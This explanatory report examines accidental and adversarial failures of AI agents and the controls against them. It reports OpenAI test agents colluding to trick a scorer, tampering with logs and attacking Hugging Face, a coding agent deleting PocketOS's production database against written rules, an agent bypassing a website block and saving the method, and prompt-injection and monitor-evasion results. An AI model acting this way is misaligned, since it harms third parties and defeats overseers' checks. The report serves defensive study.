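Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail on purpose. With a 20% probability of an injected fault, most of the 15 models they tested completed nearly as many tasks as before. The two studies measured different things, which may help explain why their results look opposite. Rabanser and colleagues scored fault robustness by dividing the share of tasks solved with faults by the share solved without them. An agent that finished a task by getting around an error unsafely would do well on that score, but Jha and colleagues would count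 it as a meltdown. The errors also differed. Many of the injected faults would go away on a second try, but retrying doesn't help when a file doesn't exist.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has lagged behind accuracy in models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over that time the models became much more accurate, but a combined score for reliability rose only a little. The score rose moderately on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, and barely at all on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files.

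The combined score averages three things. One is consistency, which is partly a matter of whether the agent gets the same outcome each time. If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its five attempts, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets a consistency score of 1, so the measure is separate from accuracy. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. All the scores were low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Whether the remaining failures are random or cluster on particular tasks affects how well voting or a second model would work.

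Another component is robustness, both to faults and to changes in wording. Many models that coped with broken tools still did noticeably worse when the instructions were rephrased. The meltdown rate, however, varied by only 3 to 17 percentage points across rewordings of the same request, compared with about 80 points between types of error. The type of error an agent encounters therefore seems to matter more for preventing meltdowns than the wording of the request.

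The last component is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Newer models' confidence is closer to their actual success rate on average, but on GAIA it distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones no better than older models' confidence does. A control that relies on the agent to ask for help when it is unsure therefore has a weak basis.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters. In the airline simulation, the newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. This seems at odds with the finding that some meltdown behaviors increase with capability. One likely explanation is that the airline agents had a fixed set of tools and stated policies, while most of the agents in the meltdown study had a full command line and a task they could not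 properly complete. Stronger models may be better both at following stated rules and at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

### The same models with and without an attacker

Neither of these studies includes attacks, so they cannot show whether a model that is prone to accidents is also easy to attack. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on both accidents and attacks. Of the benchmark's 496 basic tasks, 55 involve no attacker. In these, the user makes an ordinary request involving email, calendars, files, databases or system administration, but the obvious shortcut is unsafe because the request is ambiguous, the information is out of date or the action can't be undone. A safe agent would check before acting, narrow the scope of the action or ask the user.

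On these 55 tasks, the share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash, and it was above a third for nine of the twelve models. The other tasks cover several kinds of attack. The published rates can be used to calculate a rank correlation between the models' order on each kind of attack and their order on the tasks without an attacker. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

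| Tasks | Average unsafe rate | Rank correlation with the no-attacker tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 41% | |
| User makes a harmful request | 35% | 0.76 |
| The same, with the request adapted to the agent's responses | 42% | 0.67 |
| Harmful goal spread over several sessions | 51% | 0.70 |
| Prompt injection in content the agent reads | 9% | 0.62 |
| Agent's saved memory tampered with beforehand | 42% | 0.69 |
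| Malicious add-on, undisguised | 21% | 0.90 |
| Malicious add-on, disguised | 62% | 0.81 |

The correlations are not close to either 0 or 1, so a developer can learn something about a model's safety against attacks by testing for accidents, which is much cheaper, but not enough to choose the safest model. A good part of the agreement comes from two models. Claude Opus 4.6 was at or near the top for every kind of task, and GLM-4.7-Flash was at or near the bottom. Without them, the correlations fall to between 0.36 and 0.83.

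The order in the middle is also uncertain. Only four of the 55 no-attacker tasks separate second place from seventh, and a rate of 35% on 55 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points. Chance would therefore produce some disagreement between the rankings, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tied for fourth place without an attacker but came eleventh against prompt injection. Qwen3.6-Plus, which tied for sixth without an attacker, came second when someone had tampered with its memory and eleventh when the attacker adapted harmful requests to its responses. An accident test is therefore useful for ruling out the weakest models but is a poor way to choose among the rest.

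The prompt injection results also show how an average can understate the risk from an attacker. Li and colleagues planted the same harmful instructions in three styles, and Qwen3.5-397B had unsafe outcomes in 0.6%, 2.2% and 24.9% of the tasks, depending on the style. The average is about 9%, but an attacker who knew these figures would choose the style with the 24.9% rate.

Adapting an attack to an agent's responses does not always make it more effective. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the harmful requests based on the agent's responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unsafe rate rose from 24% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 33% to 20%. The researchers suggest that repeated pressure made some agents more cautious.

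A single model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded all of these tasks. It was also one of the twelve models tested and came first overall, so its lead may partly reflect a bias toward its own way of working. Li and colleagues chose it after a small trial in which its judgments were the most stable and the closest to people's. They ran two of the models four times each, and the standard deviation of the unsafe rates was between two and ten points. These repeated runs did not include the no-attacker tasks.

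### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No outsider had directed them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators, including one from the research group Redwood Research, to OpenAI's offices for six days.

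That investigator, Greenblatt (2026), reported that between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model.

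The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. But METR's investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents looked for solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted access or computing resources that the group could share.

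The agents falsely believed that the scorer would fail them if it was clear that they had cheated, and they put much of their effort into making the cheating look legitimate. But the break-in was not an honest mistake, because their false belief was about the scoring, not about what they were doing to Hugging Face. At least one agent understood the situation well enough to refuse. It called the activity malicious and took no part, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

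OpenAI presumably wanted an honest measurement of the agents' skills, and the agents were working against that, so "overeager" is not a good description of their behavior either. The recruitment partly resembles prompt injection, since hundreds of agents took up a plan they had read about in messages, but those messages came from other agents taking the same test.

The agents' behavior partly fits the description of scheming. They tampered with records of their own actions, as a scheming model might, but they seem to have done so to fool the scorer. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The worst cases the investigators found were along the lines of an agent submitting malicious code with a misleading description.

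Commentators have therefore disagreed about the incident. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) called it an "accidental attack". The blog Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) described it as confirming earlier predictions about AI more completely than its author had thought possible. The two views are closer than they sound, because the attack was an accident from OpenAI's point of view, since nobody there intended it, but the agents carried it out deliberately.

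For someone designing a control, how the agents treated the scorer matters more than their motive. They studied it, ran experiments on it and shared the results, and some gave up their own chance of passing to give the others information. When one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. An adaptive attacker behaves this way, so the incident belongs with adversarial failures whether or not the agents were scheming. Because the agents shared what they found, their attempts were also far from independent. A gap that a single agent would find once in a thousand attempts becomes available to all of them as soon as one posts it.

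The evidence has limits. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded how well safeguards worked. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts from a single week, although OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Their conclusions about motive rest largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced an action.

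### Actions, frequencies and responses to a control

Asking whether accidental and adversarial failures "look different" can mean three things, and there is much better evidence on one than on the other two.

Accidental and adversarial failures involve many of the same types of action. Agents explore systems, escalate privileges, get around restrictions and contact strangers even when no adversary is involved. Designers of controls therefore can't assume that such an action comes from an attacker, or that an agent with good intentions won't attempt it. Some details of the actions probably differ. For example, an outsider stealing data needs it sent somewhere they can collect it, and an agent is unlikely to pick that address by accident. None of these studies compared accidents and attacks command by command, so they can't show how useful such details would be for telling the two apart.

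The frequencies of both accidents and attacks remain unknown. The 64.9% applies to runs in which an error had already occurred, and it would have been quite different with another mix of errors. If one task in twenty ran into an error like these and the rest went as smoothly as the comparison runs, about 3.5% of all tasks would involve a meltdown. If one task in five did, the figure would be about 13%. Jha and colleagues did not measure how often real tasks run into such errors. The rates in *AgentCanary* also depend on its designers' choice of tasks, so the 41% without an attacker and the 9% for prompt injection do not show that accidents are more common than successful injections.

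Incident reports can't fill this gap because they count failures but not the occasions when a failure could have happened. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face also influenced one another, so they are closer to one failure than to 700. The Decoder reports that after the break-in, METR urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. To turn such logs into failure rates, companies would also have to publish how many comparable runs went normally.

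Evidence is most limited on how failures respond to a control. Three of the errors in the meltdown study were in effect controls, since the agent was refused for lacking permission, not being an administrator, or making too many requests. Meltdowns occurred in 87% of those runs, compared with 56% for the other four errors. Some of that difference arises because an agent can only bypass a barrier if there is one. Still, the results show that agents with no hostile purpose often push against a control that stops them. In one pilot run, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized that its access to a website was blocked and stopped. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then prompted it to continue, and it bypassed the block and saved a note on how to do so for later sessions.

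Jha and colleagues also calculated the effect of limiting the number of steps in each run. A ten-step limit would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns in the main experiment but cut off 11% of the successful error-free runs. A three-step limit would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns but cut off half of those runs. They did not test these limits against attacks. Li and colleagues tested three add-on defenses against five kinds of attack but left out the tasks without an attacker. None of these studies tested the same control on the same agent against both accidents and attacks, so they cannot show whether a control that misses few accidents would also miss few attacks.

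## Limits on access and ways to undo damage

Some controls either limit what an agent can affect or provide a way to undo the damage, so they don't need to detect that an action is harmful. If an agent's password doesn't open a company's live database, the agent can't use that password to delete the database, whether the agent is confused, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own. The cause of the failure still affects how hard the agent tries to get around the limit and whether it also targets the backups.

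### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, customers and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent, the commercial tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes.

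PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a mismatched credential and decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one deletion request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later the database and its backups appeared to be gone.

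Crane's most recent other backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them, and he spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch.

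They agree on much less about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and wrote that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed at all. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that the company did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Both accounts may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Railway lists are limited by workspace or project, while Crane also wanted limits by type of operation. A token for the production project alone might still have allowed the deletion, but one that could only manage domains would not have.

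The accounts also differ on the backups. According to Railway's documentation, as Crane quoted it, wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored, but the data survived because the agent's request had not erased every copy. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The older route that the agent used had no such delay, and Railway has since added one.

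When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, the deletion was an honest mistake, although taking a token from an unrelated file was overeager. But a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent had also been given written rules against destructive commands and broke them, which led Crane to describe such rules as "advisory, not enforcing".

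### What each control checks

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as giving a component exactly the rights its job needs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (a login that belongs to a program). Someone other than the agent has to choose its rights, because *FORTIS* (2026) found that models tend to pick more privilege than a task needs, even in ordinary conditions with no attacker.

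The other controls in the table also depend on some component outside the agent, and each fails if the agent can change or bypass that component.

| Control | What it checks | Component that checks | What the agent must be unable to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Whether this credential allows this operation on this resource | The database, cloud service or operating system | Broader credentials, and the power to grant rights |
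| Sandbox | Whether a program may open this file or contact this address | The operating system or a virtual machine | The sandbox's settings, and any way to run commands outside it |
| Spending or rate limit | Whether the running total is below a cap | The payment provider or the service that receives requests | The counter, the cap, and other accounts |
| Staged commit | Whether someone has approved the accumulated changes | The filesystem or service that holds them back | The commit command, and the original data |
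| Backup | Whether an intact earlier copy exists | A storage service with its own credentials | The copies, and the setting for how long to keep them |

A spending or rate limit bounds harm but does not prevent it. If the cap is *c* dollars a day and *T* days pass before anyone notices, the loss is at most *cT*. The same bound applies to an agent stuck in a loop and to a thief, but a thief will try to make *T* longer by avoiding notice. Rate limits cannot stop a single destructive action. The PocketOS deletion took one request, which any usable limit would have allowed.

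### One credential and three causes

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a staging environment, and the agent finds a credential that also opens production. Agents do handle such credentials carelessly. *SNARE* (2026), which tests agents for overeager behavior, describes an ordinary database migration in which all four agents shown leaked production credentials.

The agent might delete the production volume because it mistakes the credential and the volume for staging ones, or because an outsider planted an instruction in a log file that it read while tidying. It might also correctly identify what the credential opens and delete the volume deliberately to destroy the production data.

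| Control | Mistake | Injection | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found credential works only in staging | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it until the agent finds a broader credential |
| Sandbox with no production credentials and no route to production | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it unless something outside acts on the agent's behalf |
| Rate limit | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Staged commit | Stops it if the reviewer notices | Stops it if the reviewer notices, but the outsider may have disguised it | Stops it if the reviewer notices, but the agent may have disguised it |
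| Backup the agent can delete | Usually restores the data | Fails if the outsider targets the backup too | Fails if the agent targets the backup too |
| Backup the agent can't delete | Restores the data | Restores the data | Restores the data if someone notices in time |

Accidental and adversarial failures call for similar limits on credentials. A mistaken agent may also look for a broader credential, as Cursor did and as many agents did in the tests by Jha and colleagues. But an accident involves whichever credential the agent happens to come across, while an adversary will use the broadest one it can find. A team that wants protection from both has to narrow or remove every credential within the agent's reach, including old ones in forgotten files. Narrowing only the credential issued to the agent would not have helped PocketOS.

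A sandbox has a similar weakness if the agent needs some outside access. Blocking access to production by network address would probably not have worked at PocketOS, because the same Railway API managed volumes in both environments. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email, where an injected instruction can still put private data in a plausible message.

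Companies must keep backups longer to protect against adversaries as well as accidents. If a company keeps each backup for 30 days and nobody notices a harmful change for 40, every remaining copy contains the damage. Accidents sometimes go unnoticed for that long by chance, but an adversary can choose changes that are hard to notice.

### Backups beyond the agent's authority

A backup protects against both accidents and attacks only if the agent has no power to change or delete it. If the same credential lets an agent erase both the original and the backup, the agent may do so by accident, and an attacker will try to do so deliberately. Many developers rely on git to recover earlier versions of their files, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can usually delete.

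A backup that an AI agent can't reach can still fail for other reasons. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, about a month before its premiere. The newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted everything. On the first day TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). After investigating, it blamed human error and said no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

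This is not an established agent failure. The broadcaster's program director attributed the problem to a failed backup, an explanation that applies regardless of who deleted the edit. The raw footage survived, so the producers could cut the season again, but hundreds of days of work were lost and the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 has not publicly explained why the backup failed. Teams can find many such faults beforehand by regularly restoring from a backup and checking the result, which helps against both accidents and attacks.

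Railway's 48-hour delay before deleting a volume protects against mistakes, but not reliably against attacks if the agent also manages the account holder's inbox. Railway emails the account holder a link for canceling the deletion, according to a support exchange posted by meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The user there saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same mistake, and the delay would make it harmless. But an adversary could have an agent that manages the inbox remove the email and wait two days.

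### How well undo works in tests

Researchers have built few ways for agents to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to reverse effects outside the agent's own system were even rarer.

These controls are clearly needed. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were at least partly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are probably more likely to report severe losses, so these figures may overstate how often damage is permanent. In 42% of the cases the researchers analyzed for impact, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, where a project's version history would not have helped.

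Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user commits them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but it can't commit its own changes or edit its own access rules. The operating system's kernel enforces this, so the protection doesn't depend on how the agent phrases a command.

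YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes, but they had not yet taken effect and the user could still reject them. In one of these three, the agent saw that a deployment script had deleted the source code but took this for normal deployment behavior.

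These are encouraging results for honest mistakes, although the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot. An agent deleting files on purpose has no reason to go back to a snapshot, so we can infer little about attacks from the eight self-corrections. Holding changes back works whatever the agent's goal, but it depends on a user noticing the damage, and nobody played the user in the three remaining tasks.

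On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS succeeded about as often as plain Claude Code (99% vs. 98%) and interrupted the user less than half as often, because it only prompted for access to files outside the project. Staging changes can therefore burden users less than permission prompts do, at least for files.

Restoring data can itself do damage. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran eight tests in which an agent edited a file, another person edited it afterward, and the researchers then restored the version from before the agent's edit. The other person's work disappeared every time. They also tested a method that compares the original version, the agent's version and the current version. When the agent and the person had changed different paragraphs, this method removed only the agent's edit. When they had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to decide.

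Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for an exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted can put it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The second condition seems to conflict with keeping backups out of the agent's reach. Designers can satisfy both by letting the agent restore from a backup but not alter or delete it. They should also save the current state before any restoration, since a hijacked agent could use the restore command to wipe out a colleague's recent work. Similarly, YoloFS keeps later snapshots when the user goes back to an earlier one, so the user can reverse a mistaken restoration.

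*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the affected data before any action that the system classifies as destructive. This uses less storage than saving everything, but if the classifier mislabels a destructive action as harmless, there may be no copy to restore.

### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because a language model reads its user's request and outside content as one stream of text. Information-flow defenses keep the two apart. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but can't call tools and can only return values, such as a date or an amount. Separate software labels each value with its origin and blocks it from reaching a sensitive tool if the label doesn't allow it.

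CaMeL, released by Google researchers in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything from outside. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, but someone has planted instructions in the notice to redirect a different payment. The program already consists of reading the notice, finding the rent order and updating it, so the planted instructions can't add a step. They could still affect the amount, so CaMeL also checks where each value came from.

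In the earlier example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The privileged model writes a program that lists the branches on the company's server and deletes the old ones. A check on origins doesn't block the program, because the instruction came from the user and the list came from a trusted server. The program then deletes the colleagues' branches because the plan itself was wrong. A model with a hidden goal could write a harmful plan in the same way.

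*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this boundary explicit in a formal definition. It compares an agent under attack with a reference agent, which represents what the attacker could learn through the user's task anyway. For each agent, consider all the pairs of possible values of the user's data that the attacker could tell apart. The agent is secure if

*D*(under attack) ⊆ *D*(reference),

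where *D* is the set of such pairs. In other words, the injection gives the attacker no new information. If the user's own task already causes the agent to send a private file to the wrong person, the reference agent leaks it too, and the definition still counts the agent as secure. This is reasonable for a theory of injection, but a proof of security in this sense is not a proof that the agent won't disclose something by accident.

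Information-flow rules can stop some accidents. A rule against sending confidential files to addresses taken from web pages applies to a confused agent as much as to a hijacked one. Waghmare and Sufi tested a cruder version on recorded runs. It requires approval before an agent that has read any data uses a tool that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have paused the agent at the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action. A simpler rule, which required approval before every change, would have paused it in 18. All of the gain came from treating web requests as a possible way to send data out. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the information-flow rule would have required only nine more approvals than the simpler one, but both would have required about 1.6 per run, which is a lot to ask of a user.

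*The LLMbda Calculus* notes that the guarantees hold only where the system tracks the flow of data, and systems rarely track it everywhere. Microsoft's FIDES, for example, deliberately doesn't track secrets that influence which step a program takes next.

### What narrow permissions cost

Sharma and colleagues measured both how much unneeded access a defense leaves open and how much useful work it blocks. They took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and at each point in a task offered the defense calls that the task did not need. Each of these calls has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The score for a defense is

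unneeded access left open = (weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (weight of all unneeded calls offered).

This measure applies to both accidental and adversarial failures, since a mistaken agent and a hijacked one could each use the access. The table shows three defenses in which a model, here Anthropic's Sonnet 5, writes a policy or program for each task and ordinary software enforces it. It also includes two reference points, one that allows every tool the task needs, with any settings, and one that allows only the exact calls in the benchmark's solution.

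| | Unneeded access left open | Attacks allowed, of 609 | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed tools, any settings | 35.5% | 99 | | |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 | 31% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 | 23% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 | 41% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Exact calls only | 0.2% | 1 | | |

The three defenses leave about the same amount of access open, with differences within the margin of error, but they differ widely in how much legitimate work they prevent. Progent, which updates its list of allowed calls as results come in, completed as many tasks as an agent without a defense, while AC4A's completion rate was 35 percentage points lower. CaMeL allowed the fewest attacks but refused the most legitimate calls. In the rent example, it refused the correct payment update along with the wrong ones, presumably because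 the new amount came from an untrusted notice.

The last row shows how much tighter permissions could be if someone knew in advance exactly which calls a task needed. Usually nobody knows this, since users give an agent a task partly to avoid working out the steps. Progent's results suggest that adjusting permissions during the task is better than fixing them at the start. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's initial list of permissions, unneeded access rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, and the share of necessary calls it allowed barely changed.

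People may also remove restrictions that block too much. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked tests and builds, after which the agent's software kept offering to run the command outside the sandbox. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. When designers compare a strict control with a looser one, they should account for how often people will switch off the strict one.

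### Harm that no backup can reverse

Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations in the cases Zhong and colleagues analyzed. A backup can't undo a leak, because the owner still has the data and the harm is that someone else has it too. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise points out that some actions only look reversible, because restoring a file doesn't retract a release the company has already published, and canceling a call doesn't remove data someone has copied.

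Irreversible actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how reversible their effects are, and labeled 115 irreversible, more than half of the 203 that change anything. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, his ratings matched only half the time. Where they differed, he usually rated the effects harder to undo.

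Designers have to limit an agent before it can disclose a secret, at the point where it reads the secret or gains a way to send it out. YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens a file outside the project, such as a production credential stored elsewhere on the machine. If an agent has already read such a credential, the owner can replace it so that the old one stops working, but this can't recover data that someone has already taken with the old one.

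## Automated checks on each action

Limits on access can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. For example, an agent allowed to delete branches can delete the wrong one. Some developers therefore add an automated check on each action before it runs. One example is Claude Code's auto mode, which is meant to block dangerous actions whatever their cause. By November 12, 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

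### The path of one action

Auto mode first applies fixed rules that allow read-only tools, such as text search, and edits to files inside the project. Users can add their own allow rules, but auto mode suspends any broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Narrow rules stay in force, though Anthropic's documentation warns that they can still allow a destructive argument the rule's author didn't foresee.

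Anthropic exempts project edits from the check because users can review them through version control. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that this exemption leaves a large gap. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches or stored files, cancel jobs and restart services. Of the agent's 253 changes, 93 were file edits that skipped the check, and 51 of those were unauthorized. When the usual command was missing, the agent often instead edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. It wasn't trying to evade the check, but an attacker could use the same gap.

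A separate probe scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as web pages and command output, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place. The warning helps only against prompt injection, so an agent that misreads an ordinary list of branches doesn't get one.

Actions that no allow rule covers, including most shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model instructed to judge them. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model receives the same input again and reasons before making the final decision. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or bypassing review. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized unless the user has said otherwise,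 so a request to "clean up old branches" should not be enough to authorize deleting branches on a shared server.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. Three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user. If no user is present, the process ends. Harmless sessions can reach these limits because false alarms cluster in practice. For example, a classifier that isn't configured to treat a company's server as trusted may block every attempt to use it. If false alarms were independent, harmless sessions would rarely reach the limits. At the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic reports, it would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty false alarms.

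### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage, in which the model reasons, removes about 95% of the fast filter's false alarms. It also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the thefts that the filter had stopped, so it accounts for more than half of the final misses in both sets.

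These figures can't show that accidents are three times as hard to catch as attacks. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the thefts is about 4% to 7%, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but the two sets differ in more than their cause. The overeager actions are real, and Anthropic found them because an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The thefts are generated, and all of them involve sending data out, whereas overeager agents also delete branches and overwrite shared work. A fair test would compare the same kinds of harm under both causes.

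Figures from OpenAI suggest that how often a check misses harmful actions depends heavily on the kind of harm. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar check for Codex, the company's coding agent. Most of the agent's actions run inside a sandbox, and a second model reviews requests to act outside it. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions but only 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections that involved running malicious code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the injection set also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, almost the same as for overeager actions. According to the paper, the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it judged the damage not serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed.

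OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved, which implies a false alarm rate of about 0.9%. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the sandbox handles most routine actions before they reach the reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. OpenAI warns that the check doesn't protect against scheming, since a scheming model could make a harmful request look benign or do damage inside the sandbox.

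Retries make a given miss rate more serious: at 17%, three independent tries would give a 43% chance of at least one miss.

### Misread consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

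Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information to show whether an action is authorized. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the 128 requests from Ji and colleagues. The three products' checks missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorized actions. But 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. One such rule allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files.

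Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the rule and reran the checks on the same actions. They also reran the checks with the original requests, and the rates differed slightly from those in the first run.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
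| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The two error rates for each product originally added up to slightly more than 100%. A coin toss would do about as well. If a check receives no information that separates harmful actions from harmless ones, it blocks both with the same probability *b*, so

miss rate + false alarm rate = (1 − *b*) + *b* = 100%.

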